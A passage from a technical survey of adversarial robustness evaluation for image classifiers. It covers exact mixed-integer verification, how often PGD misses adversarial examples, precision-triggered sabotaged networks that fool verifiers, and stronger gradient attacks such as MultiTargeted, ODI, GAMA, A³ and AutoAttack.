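A mixed-integer program is the problem of finding values, some of which must be whole numbers, that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Most of a ReLU network already has this form. Each unit first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which is a linear equation, and the box is two linear inequalities per pixel. The exception is the ReLU itself, which turns the sum s into the output r = max(s, 0).

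Suppose s stays between a negative number l and a positive number u while the picture moves around the box. Tjeng and colleagues give the unit a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and replace the ReLU with four inequalities:

- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ s
- r ≤ u · a
- r ≤ s − l · (1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force r = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0, so the unit is off. If a = 1, the second and fourth force r = s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0, so the unit is on. In each case, the remaining inequality only repeats a bound on s.

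The program's last condition is that some wrong class scores higher than the true class. If the solver finds values that meet every condition, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the network is safe on that picture.

In the earlier one-input example, the margin is −0.1 + 0.5t + 4 · max(0, −t − 0.05), with t between −0.1 and 0.1. The unit's sum, −t − 0.05, ranges from l = −0.15 to u = 0.05. When the unit is off, t is at least −0.05 and the margin is at most −0.05. When the unit is on, the margin is −0.3 − 3.5t, which reaches +0.05 at t = −0.1. The solver checks both cases, so it finds the error that is missed when PGD starts at the original input.

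With n such units there are 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, too many to check one at a time. The solver starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program it can solve quickly. This relaxed problem permits some outputs that a real ReLU can't produce. If l = −1 and u = 1, for example, a unit with s = 0 and a = 0.5 may output up to 0.5 instead of 0. But every real adversarial example also satisfies the relaxed problem, so if it has no solution, one calculation rules out all the combinations. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, fixes its a at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case.

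In the worst case, the solver still has to work through exponentially many combinations. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, as Jia and Rinard note in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020). Running the network on a proposed adversarial example is an easy way to check it, but no known algorithm can find one or rule one out in polynomial time for every network.

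### Only unstable units need a search

The unit is off throughout the box if u is at most 0, and on throughout if l is at least 0. In both cases it is linear over the box and needs no binary variable, so the search involves only unstable units, those that can switch on or off within S. In the one-input example with a budget of 0.04, s runs only from −0.09 to −0.01, so the unit is always off and the largest margin is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.04 = −0.08.

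The solver therefore needs good values for l and u before it starts. Interval arithmetic computes them quickly by adding up the most extreme contributions that each unit in the previous layer could make, but the resulting range can be too wide because those units may never reach their extremes on the same picture. Linear programming gives narrower ranges but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and switch to linear programming only for units whose sign is still uncertain. They compute the ranges for the box around one picture. When they used the ranges for all valid pictures instead, the average time per image on one network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

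Certified training, used for some of the networks below, minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss an attack finds.

| Network | ReLU units | Unstable units (average) | Time per image (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, same architecture, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, one hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
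| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, residual, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

Although 121 unstable units allow more than 10³⁶ combinations, the solver finished over 95% of images on the first network without splitting on any unit. The number of unstable units doesn't fully explain the solve times. The residual network has the most unstable units but is among the fastest to solve, partly because the solver can drop a wrong class if its highest possible score is below another class's lowest. The solver eliminated about seven classes per image on the residual network and none on the 500-unit network.

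### How many errors PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues gave the solver up to 20 minutes per image. In five of their tests, it reached a definite answer for all 10,000 MNIST test images, so the "exact" column below shows true error rates. The last column shows the best upper bound from earlier methods, which can prove some images safe but leave others undecided.

| Training and budget | No attack | PGD | Exact | Earlier upper bound |
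|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Certified, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Certified, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |

PGD missed 27 errors on the certified network at a budget of 0.1, 309 at 0.3 and 976 at 0.4. On the PGD-trained network, it missed 71. PGD's figure is still closer to the true value than the earlier upper bound is in every row.

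These error rates include images that the network gets wrong without an attack, which makes PGD look better than it is. Among correctly classified images that have an adversarial example, PGD missed 11% at 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. For the PGD-trained network, it missed 12%.

PGD may have missed some of these examples because it ran with too few steps or restarts. Tjeng and colleagues call their PGD a strong first-order attack, but they don't give its number of steps or restarts for this comparison. The 200 steps in their appendix are for training the last network in the table, at a budget of 0.15. The four certified networks share an architecture but were trained separately, so the table alone can't separate the effect of a larger budget from differences between the networks.

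Testing one fixed network with a longer attack addresses both problems. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained an MNIST network for a budget of 0.4 and attacked it with 200 steps of PGD and ten restarts. PGD found error rates of 3.90% at a budget of 0.2, 6.12% at 0.3 and 10.34% at 0.4. The verified error rates were 4.48%, 8.05% and 14.88%, but these count every image the solver couldn't settle as an error, so PGD missed at most 0.58, 1.93 and 4.54 percentage points. This upper bound grows with the budget, although unsettled images could account for part of the growth.

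The largest gaps on ReLU networks appear in figures that Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues published and Jia and Rinard reprint. These networks were trained for robustness with a method designed to keep the number of unstable units low. PGD missed an adversarial example if an image withstood its attack but the solver found one within two minutes. The last column gives the share of such images, calculated by subtracting the two middle columns (images proved safe and images still unsettled after two minutes) from accuracy under PGD.

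| Small convolutional network | Accuracy under PGD | Proved safe | Unsettled | Missed errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 0.75% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.05% | 80.68% | 1.02% | 10.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.92% | 45.93% | 1.86% | 2.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.78% | 20.27% | 2.47% | 4.04% |

At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD overstates this network's robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The figures don't show how many of the adversarial examples that PGD missed could have been found with more restarts or a better gradient attack.

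PGD's misses on these networks don't contradict Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, because a mixed-integer solver works from the network's weights and isn't a first-order attack.

### Why the misses cluster near the budget

A picture's minimum adversarial distortion is the smallest budget at which it has an adversarial example. An exact solver can compute this distortion by minimizing the size of the change instead of fixing a budget in advance. Tjeng and colleagues take the measure from a 2017 paper on ground-truth adversarial examples by Carlini, Katz and colleagues, who used another type of exact solver.

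Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distortion and ran PGD from one random start on each. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as that distortion approached ε.

They attribute this to the share of the box from which PGD climbs to an adversarial example, which they expect to shrink as the minimum distortion gets closer to the budget. This happens in the one-input example, where the minimum distortion is about 0.086 and PGD finds the error from any start below −0.05. The share of the interval below −0.05 is a third with a budget of 0.15, a quarter with a budget of 0.1, and about a fifth with a budget of 0.087.

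When an input has many pixels, a minimum distortion near ε also leaves an attack little room for error. Suppose the score is linear and an imperfect attack leaves some pixels at the wrong face of the box. If the minimum distortion is half of ε, the attack still succeeds when the misplaced pixels account for up to 25% of the total gradient size, Σᵢ|gᵢ|, but this limit falls to 2.5% if the minimum distortion is 95% of ε. PGD can misplace pixels on a deep network because the gradient changes across the box, though it wouldn't misplace any if the score were linear.

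This doesn't fully explain the data. When Tjeng and colleagues compared images with the same minimum distortion, PGD did worse on the networks trained for larger budgets, although a larger budget should leave more room for mistakes. PGD may do worse because the gradient changes more often in a larger box. The average number of unstable units rises from 121 in the network trained for a budget of 0.1 to 173 in the one trained for 0.4.

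The clustering matters for training because training against a budget of ε does not penalize errors on changes larger than ε. Many pictures may therefore end up with a minimum distortion close to ε, just outside or just inside the box. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by deliberately training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget. Such a network would look robust under PGD but still be easy to fool.

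### An "eight" that the solver turns into a "two"

Gowal and colleagues examined one miss in detail, using a medium-sized network that they trained with interval bounds for a perturbation budget of 0.1. The image was number 1,365 in the MNIST test set, a handwritten 8. They ran 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts, and the network still classified the worst result as an 8. A mixed-integer solver then found an image within the same budget that the network classifies as a 2.

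Ten failed restarts are weak evidence that such an error is hard to reach. If PGD finds an error from 10% of starts, ten restarts will all miss it about a third of the time.

To see why PGD failed, Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on the flat slice of the box that passes through the original picture, PGD's result and the solver's result. They saw two causes, which they say often occur together when PGD fails.

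The adversarial region in this slice is confined to one corner of the box, and PGD can keep bouncing between the edges without landing there unless its steps become small enough. Step size alone can't explain this, because on a linear score PGD reaches the best corner with steps of any size and stays there. The bouncing also requires the gradient to change sign between steps, which happens only if the loss is curved or kinked.

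The other cause is that the gradient points towards PGD's result and away from the solver's over a large part of the slice. As in the one-input example, smaller steps don't fix this, but a better starting point can.

The plot shows only two of the box's 784 dimensions, and PGD's path may leave that slice. The plot makes both explanations plausible for this image but can't show how often either one causes a miss.

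### Binarized networks

Jia and Rinard verified binarized networks, whose activations are 0 or 1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. Such a network is equivalent to a large logical formula, and a solver for such formulas determined whether an adversarial example exists for every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10. With no image left undecided, the gap between accuracy under PGD and exact accuracy consists entirely of images whose adversarial examples PGD missed.

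The gaps between accuracy under PGD and true robust accuracy are large. On the smaller MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, the two figures are 80.70% and 66.42%. These networks are unusually hard for PGD because a unit that outputs only 0 or 1 has zero slope almost everywhere. PGD has to substitute the slope of a smooth function, and the result depends heavily on which function it uses.

Jia and Rinard trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture at 8/255 with several versions of this substitute slope, and used each version in both training and testing:

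| Substitute slope in PGD | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Smooth (tanh) | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Smooth, adjusted every epoch to strengthen the attack | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| The same, plus adversarial examples from the exact solver | 26.41% | 22.55% |

The first three networks look about equally robust under PGD, but the third is actually almost twice as robust as the first. Training against a weak attack mostly taught the first network to resist that attack. During the last network's final ten epochs of training, the exact solver supplied adversarial examples for training images on which PGD had failed to find any, which raised the true robust accuracy by another 2.5 points.

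### Which networks an exact solver can handle

An exact solver with a time limit can find fewer errors than PGD. Tjeng and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi for their main results. When they switched to the open-source solver GLPK, it ran out of time on almost 4% of images for the certified MNIST network with perturbations up to 0.1. It found an error rate of only 3.50%, while PGD found 4.11%.

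Whether a solver finishes depends more on how the network was trained than on its size. Gowal and colleagues obtained useful bounds on the error rate for CIFAR-10 networks with up to 230,000 hidden units by training them with interval bounds and giving the solver ten minutes per image. For the networks they trained with PGD, the solver couldn't improve on the trivial upper bound of 100%. Exact solving was also too slow for their network with 1.8 million hidden units on a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, even though they had trained it for verification.

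Certified training can also make a network a poor test of PGD. It tends to produce networks with few unstable units, which are close to linear within the box, and PGD works best on linear functions. PGD might therefore miss more errors on ordinary PGD-trained networks. But many CIFAR-10 images have minimum distortions far below the usual budget, and PGD finds those errors easily. The exact results don't show which effect is larger.

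Images on which the solver times out add to the uncertainty. The solver and PGD probably both have the most trouble with images whose minimum distortion is close to ε, so the unresolved images may include a disproportionate share of the adversarial examples that PGD misses. For the larger of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks, at ε = 0.3, the solver timed out on 24.1% of the 1,000 images it tried.

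More recent verifiers replace the general-purpose solver with a search designed for neural networks. They divide the problem into smaller parts, as a mixed-integer solver does, but use fast bounds to rule out each part. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) counts β-CROWN, MN-BaB and GCP-CROWN, all from 2021 or 2022, among the state of the art. Such verifiers can run partly or entirely on a graphics processor, which makes them much faster. The problem remains NP-complete, so better hardware and bounds let them handle a wider range of networks but don't guarantee an answer for every network. Some gradient attacks now use the same branching search.

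### Proofs about idealized arithmetic

A verifier's proof normally concerns a network that computes with real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The result also depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images the network processes at once.

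Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this difference. They took the MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues had verified at 0.1 and added a unit that computes a sum like the one above. The network gives wrong answers if the result matches the precision they chose as a trigger. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic on the same images. Other versions used the order of the additions as the trigger.

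Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. None reliably detected the version of the network that reacts to numerical precision, or the hardest of the versions that react to the order of operations. All ten detected the easiest one. They also prove that the usual ways of bounding a network's output can fail in this way whenever the order of operations is unknown or varies.

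These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an ordinary network, rounding changes the scores only slightly, so it should affect the answer only where the margin is almost zero. However, Jia and Rinard mention earlier work that used rounding errors to construct adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier had certified as robust.

Rounding weakens the evidence against PGD much less than it weakens the proofs of safety, because anyone can check a solver's adversarial examples by running them on the deployed network, but a proof that none exist can't be checked this way. If the network misclassifies the examples, rounding can only have made the solver undercount the errors that PGD missed.

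## Better targets and better starting points for gradient attacks

Exact solvers prove that PGD misses errors, but they don't prove that every gradient attack would miss them. Standard PGD maximizes one loss for all wrong classes together and starts from a uniformly random point. Gradient attacks that use a different target or starting point find errors that standard PGD misses.

### An error on the far side of the interval

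Suppose an attacker can change one input by any δ between −1 and 1, and there are two wrong classes, A and B. Their leads, meaning their scores minus the true class's score, are

A: −0.2 + 0.1δ

B: −0.5 − 0.7δ

The margin is the larger of the two leads. At δ = 0 it equals A's lead and has slope +0.1, so an attack that maximizes the margin moves right and stops at δ = 1. The margin there is −0.1, so the classifier is still correct. An attack that maximizes B's lead moves left to δ = −1, where B's lead is +0.2 and the classifier is wrong.

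The two lines cross at δ = −0.375. The attack on the margin finds the error only if it starts to the left of that point, and a uniform random start has a 31% chance of landing there. An attack that targets A in one run and B in another always finds the error, because each lead is a straight line with a single maximum on the interval.

Cross-entropy happens to find this error from δ = 0. Its gradient weights each wrong class's slope by that class's probability, and B's steep slope outweighs A's. If every score were ten times larger, A would be about 20 times as probable as B at δ = 0, and cross-entropy would also push the attack to the right.

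The 31% success rate depends on there being only one input. In that case, 20 random starts would all fail only about once in 1,800 tries. Let δ instead be the average of 3,072 separate pixel changes, each between −1 and 1. Random pixel changes mostly cancel, so δ at a uniform start has a standard deviation of about 0.01, and a start to the left of −0.375 would be 36 standard deviations from the mean. Every uniform restart then follows A and misses the error, while aiming at B still succeeds every time.

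### Aiming at each wrong class

Gowal and colleagues call this approach MultiTargeted. Like BETA, which Robey and colleagues later built for training, it runs PGD once for each wrong class, increasing that class's margin over the correct class. BETA keeps the result with the largest margin, whereas MultiTargeted can stop as soon as the network misclassifies the picture, even if not as the target class. If the budget allows more than one start per class, MultiTargeted repeats the cycle from new random points.

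The idea was used before it was named. Samarth Gupta's May 2018 submission to the public MNIST challenge optimized the score difference for a well-chosen target class, and it was the best attack on the list at the time.

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best possible attack if the set S of allowed inputs is convex, the network is linear on S, and the attack runs once for each wrong class. The margin is the largest lead any wrong class has over the true class, so its maximum over S is also the maximum of one class's lead. Each lead is linear, so gradient ascent on it can't get stuck at a poor local maximum, as gradient ascent on the margin can.

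The advantage is largest on robust networks. In the test with a million random linear classifiers and three classes, attacking the margin from two random starts always found an error when both wrong classes could overtake the true one, but only 92.39% of the time when just one could. A robust network has few classes within reach, so an attack that moves towards the wrong target class is more likely to fail.

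The proof doesn't extend to networks that are nonlinear within the box. Gowal and colleagues construct cases where the set of reachable scores isn't convex, and in some of them the ordinary margin attack is more likely to succeed.

Targeting each of nine wrong classes doesn't have to take more computation than random restarts. Twenty untargeted runs of 100 steps take 2,000 gradient computations per picture, while two runs of the same length for each target take 1,800. With 1,000 classes, targeting every wrong class takes too much computation, so attackers usually target only the few wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture.

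Gowal and colleagues compared the two attacks using the same number of gradient evaluations. They tuned PGD's optimizer, step size and loss separately for each network but used fixed settings for MultiTargeted. The last column counts an image as an error if any of their attacks fooled the network on it.

| Network | Gradients per picture | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
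| Mądry's group, MNIST | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| Mądry's group, CIFAR-10 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

On CIFAR-10, one MultiTargeted run per class did better than hundreds of random restarts of ordinary PGD, and further PGD restarts hardly helped. On MNIST, ordinary PGD did slightly better. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is far from linear within the box of allowed perturbations, so the number of starts matters more there than the target.

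The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 with extra "denoising" blocks appeared more robust than a plain ResNet-152 under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### Starting points that differ in their scores

Tashiro and colleagues keep the attack and change where it starts. Uniform starts give almost identical scores, so they choose a random direction in the space of scores instead of the space of pixels. Their method, output-diversified initialization (ODI), has three steps:

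1. Draw a weight between −1 and 1 for each class, which gives a vector w.
2. Take two gradient steps that raise w · z, the weighted sum of the scores z.
3. Run PGD from the resulting point, and draw a new w for the next restart.

If w has a high weight for "truck" and a low one for "cat", the attack moves to a part of the box where "truck" scores well relative to "cat". In the example with 3,072 pixels, reversing w reverses the direction of the first steps, so half the draws push δ to the left. With a step as large as the budget, the attack then lands near δ = −1, where B is ahead. Each restart therefore finds the error with probability 1/2, while uniform starts almost never find it. ODI doesn't need B to be specified as the target.

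Tashiro and colleagues ran PGD for two fewer steps after ODI to offset the two extra steps and keep the computation equal. ODI lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on the CIFAR-10 network and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network, but only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. They suggest that diverse scores matter more in networks with more non-linear layers, where the pixel distance between two images predicts the distance between their scores less well.

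The saving in computation is large. The 44.45% took 400 gradients per picture, while Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD used 180,000 to reach 44.51%. With 3,000 gradients, ODI reached 44.00%, slightly below MultiTargeted's result with 180,000.

### A guided start

A random direction can still be a poor one, so Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, use the network's own early responses to steer the attack. Their guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) maximizes

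max_{j≠y} p_j(x + δ) − p_y(x + δ) + λ · ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, so the first two terms are a margin between probabilities instead of scores. The last term increases with any change in the network's output. Its weight λ shrinks to zero during the run, so the final steps maximize only the margin.

The gradient of the last term is a sum over classes, each weighted by how far its probability has already moved. If the first steps raise "truck" more than "dog", later steps push harder on "truck", an effect similar to momentum. At the original image no probability has moved, so the term's gradient is zero. GAMA therefore starts from a random corner of the box, with every pixel shifted by +ε or −ε. This changes a linear score about 1.7 times as much as a uniform random start does.

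GAMA-MT combines the guided term with separate runs at the five wrong classes with the highest scores. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 networks that Sriramanan and colleagues attacked, the results were:

| Attack, 100 steps per run | Runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 56.3% |
| GAMA | 1 | 53.0% |
| GAMA, random restarts | 5 | 52.8% |
| MultiTargeted, top five classes | 5 | 52.8% |
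| GAMA-MT, top five classes | 5 | 52.5% |

One guided run finds almost everything that five targeted runs find. Replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss accounts for some of the gain over PGD, but probably not most of it, because a single run of APGD on a rescaled margin averaged 54.8%. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches between cross-entropy and a margin loss partway through a run, which lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 to 1.39 points compared with using one loss throughout.

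### Where to spend the restarts

Most evaluations give every picture the same number of steps. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) argue that this wastes effort on pictures the attack will never fool. Before each restart, their method, A³, ranks the remaining pictures by margin and drops the hardest ones, those with the lowest margins. The dropped share rises by ten percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, and then more slowly to 97%. Meanwhile, each run grows from 25 steps to 50.

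This makes sense if missed errors are mostly near-misses. A picture on which the attack ended with a margin just below zero may need only a slightly better search, whereas one with a very negative margin probably has no adversarial example within the budget. The exact solvers' results fit this, because PGD's misses cluster where the smallest successful change is close to ε. But a picture with an isolated maximum would also have a very negative margin in every run, and A³ would stop attacking it early.

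A³ also learns its starting points. In the first restart it draws score directions at random, as ODI does, and records which ones led to errors. Later restarts draw directions biased towards those that worked. On some networks the successful starts first raised the true class's score, which seems counterproductive. Liu and colleagues suspect that the gradients of these networks are misleading.

To test how much the direction matters, they also ran a version with the learned directions reversed. On a CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and Xu had trained with their own method, accuracy was 55.47% with the reversed directions, 42.52% with random ones and 40.01% with the learned ones. All three attacks used the same number of steps.

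### AutoAttack

These refinements each have settings to choose, and researchers who test their own defence may choose them badly. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to leave no such choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as an error if any one of them fools the network:

- APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- APGD aimed at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, using a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
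- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer instead of the largest loss within the box, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

The untargeted DLR loss is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If an image of a cat scores 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", the margin is −1 and the DLR loss is −1/2. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes the margin to −100 but leaves the network's answers and the DLR loss unchanged. Rescaling the scores is enough to make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, but it can't weaken an attack that uses the DLR loss.

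Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks. The accuracy they measured was more than 30 percentage points below the published figure for eight of them. Five of the 49 show where the reductions came from:

| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, nine targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
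| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Mądry's group, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.50% |

On Zhang and Xu's network, the targeted attack found over 3,300 errors that the cross-entropy attack missed, although both use the same update rule. The loss explains part of the difference, since five untargeted runs with the DLR loss lowered accuracy to 49.40%. Targeting individual classes, with nine runs instead of five, lowered it by another 12 points. On MNIST, targeting didn't help, and nearly all of the improvement came from Square Attack, which lowered accuracy to 88.56% by itself.

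AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of every network but one, which had 52.81% in the original paper and 52.84% under AutoAttack. The original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps, so a thorough evaluation with PGD could match AutoAttack, but it required much more computation.

AutoAttack also needs more computation than newer methods. On the TRADES network, it needed 42 million forward passes for the 10,000 test images, while A³ needed 3.6 million. Accuracy was lower under A³ than under AutoAttack on all of the nearly 50 networks Liu and colleagues tried, but only by 0.1 points on average. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) instead uses a search procedure to assemble the ensemble, with AutoAttack's components among its building blocks.

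General attacks with fixed settings can miss a weakness specific to one defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose authors had already tested them with tailored attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that tailored attacks can't be automated. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

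### The record on two public networks

When Mądry and colleagues published their claim, they invited other researchers to attack one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. They released the weights in late 2017 and listed the results on two web pages, *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017). The networks haven't changed since, so the results show how much attacks have improved. The table combines entries from these lists with figures from the papers above.

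| Attack | Year | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 2017 | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD, 50 starts (MNIST) or 10 (CIFAR-10) | 2017–18 | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| PGD, tuned, at least 180 starts | 2019 | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted, plus runs on the margin | 2019 | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| PGD with ODI, tuned | 2020 | 88.13% | 44.00% |
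| AutoAttack | 2020 | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Guided Local Attack | 2021 | 88.00% | – |

Guided Local Attack still holds the MNIST record because the organizers stopped accepting submissions in May 2022. The lowest CIFAR-10 figure in these sources is ODI's 44.00%.

The improvements have become very small. On MNIST, 49 extra random starts exposed 290 more errors in 10,000 images, and the next four years of work found another 162. Only 13 of those came after ODI in February 2020. On CIFAR-10, the best result fell by 2.33 points between December 2017 and August 2018, by 0.68 points in the following year, and by 0.03 points with ODI.

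When Gowal and colleagues pooled all their attacks, accuracy fell by only 0.03 points on MNIST and not at all on CIFAR-10, compared with the best single attack. This would suggest that almost no missed errors remain if the attacks missed errors independently of each other. But nearly all of them follow the same gradients, so they would all miss an error that gradients don't lead to. Exact solvers have mostly failed on PGD-trained networks, so the true robust accuracy of these two networks could be lower than measured by an unknown amount.

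### Leaderboards and evaluations in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. In April 2026 the two figures were the same for several highly ranked networks, and for another they were 66.58% and 66.56%, after its authors added MultiTargeted. However, one network had 72.08% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 68.94% under an adapted version of APGD, which computes gradients through a smooth substitute for a component that disrupts them. The standard attack is therefore close to the best known one for most entries, but it can overestimate accuracy by about three points when a defence has an unusual component.

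Papers still use AutoAttack as the standard. Salvatore and colleagues scored networks with it in March 2026, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it in July on 1,024 validation images. Attacks seem to have converged less under other budgets. In the 2026 ImageNet test that limited the sum of all pixel changes, APGD still missed errors after five runs.

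### Which reading of the claim fails

The any-loss reading, that no first-order attack causes many more errors than PGD whatever loss it maximizes, is not true of all adversarially robust networks. Targeted APGD uses only gradients, and it reduced the accuracy of Zhang and Xu's network to little more than half of what they had reported. The reading is much closer to true for the networks that Mądry's group trained. On CIFAR-10, the best attacks find about 300 more errors than a single run of PGD, but only about 50 more than a tuned PGD with 180 restarts.

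The evidence against the same-loss reading is less direct. ODI finds more errors by changing only the starting point, which suggests that uniform restarts miss better maxima, but Tashiro and colleagues report errors, not loss values. Croce and Hein compared losses on 1,000 test images and found that APGD reached a higher average cross-entropy than PGD with momentum at any of seven step sizes, both on the networks from Mądry's group and on those trained with TRADES. This result weakens the reading but doesn't refute it, because the conjecture sets no threshold for how much the losses may differ.

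The known-attacks reading survives. After years of public attempts, the MNIST network still classifies 88% of attacked images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 44%.

MultiTargeted, ODI and GAMA all take projected gradient steps, so someone could defend the conjecture by counting them as PGD. That would make it more plausible as a claim about evaluation but less useful as an argument for training. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps on cross-entropy from one uniformly random start, which is far from the strongest attack in this broader family.

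## Other optimizers for the inner maximization

Targeted attacks and better starting points keep PGD's update step, but other attacks replace it. Some of these use the same gradients differently, while others estimate curvature, do without gradients, or use the network's weights directly. Computing gradients takes up most of a gradient attack's running time, so a fair comparison gives each such attack the same number of gradient computations.

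### Frank–Wolfe: stepping towards a corner

The Frank–Wolfe method, published in 1956, handles constraints without a projection. At each step, it finds the point of S where the linear approximation of the loss is largest and moves part of the way there. In the L-infinity box, that point is a corner:

vᵗ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))

xᵗ⁺¹ = (1 − γ) · xᵗ + γ · vᵗ

The step fraction γ lies between 0 and 1, so the new point is a weighted average of two points in the box and can't leave it. With γ = 1, the first step is FGSM. On the earlier linear classifier with two inputs, γ = 0.5 moves the point from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.55), (0.425, 0.575) and (0.4125, 0.5875). The scores are 0.1, 0 and −0.05, so the third point is misclassified.

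Avoiding the projection saves almost no computation here, because projecting onto a box takes very little. A more useful difference is that Frank–Wolfe moves each pixel in proportion to the distance it still has to travel. On CIFAR-10, seven Frank–Wolfe steps with γ = 0.5 can move a pixel 15.9 units across the 16-unit box, compared with 14 for the seven PGD steps used in training. But a pixel near one face jumps half the width of the box if its gradient changes sign, so γ has to shrink for the attack to converge.

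In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) replaced the current gradient with a running average of past gradients, known as momentum. They wanted smaller perturbations as well as faster attacks, since PGD tends to finish near the boundary of S. On an undefended ImageNet network with ε = 0.05, their Frank–Wolfe attack reached a chosen wrong class after 4.8 steps on average, compared with 8.7 for PGD. Its average perturbation size was 0.019, compared with 0.049 for PGD. On MNIST, it took 3.3 steps and PGD took 6.2. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so these tests can't show whether Frank–Wolfe finds errors that PGD misses.

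The method comes with a convergence theorem. It uses the Frank–Wolfe gap, which is the largest increase in loss that the linear approximation still promises anywhere in the box:

gap = Σᵢ (ε|gᵢ| − gᵢδᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel i. The gap is zero exactly when no permitted direction raises the loss to first order. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and the box has diameter D, Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest gap in T steps is at most

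√(2 · C · L · D² · R / T), where C = (3 − β)/(1 − β)

R is the difference in loss between the starting point and the best point in S, and β is the weight on past gradients. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound. Momentum makes the bound worse, by a factor of 2.6 at β = 0.9, although it speeds up the attack in practice. The smoothness assumption also fails for ReLU networks, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

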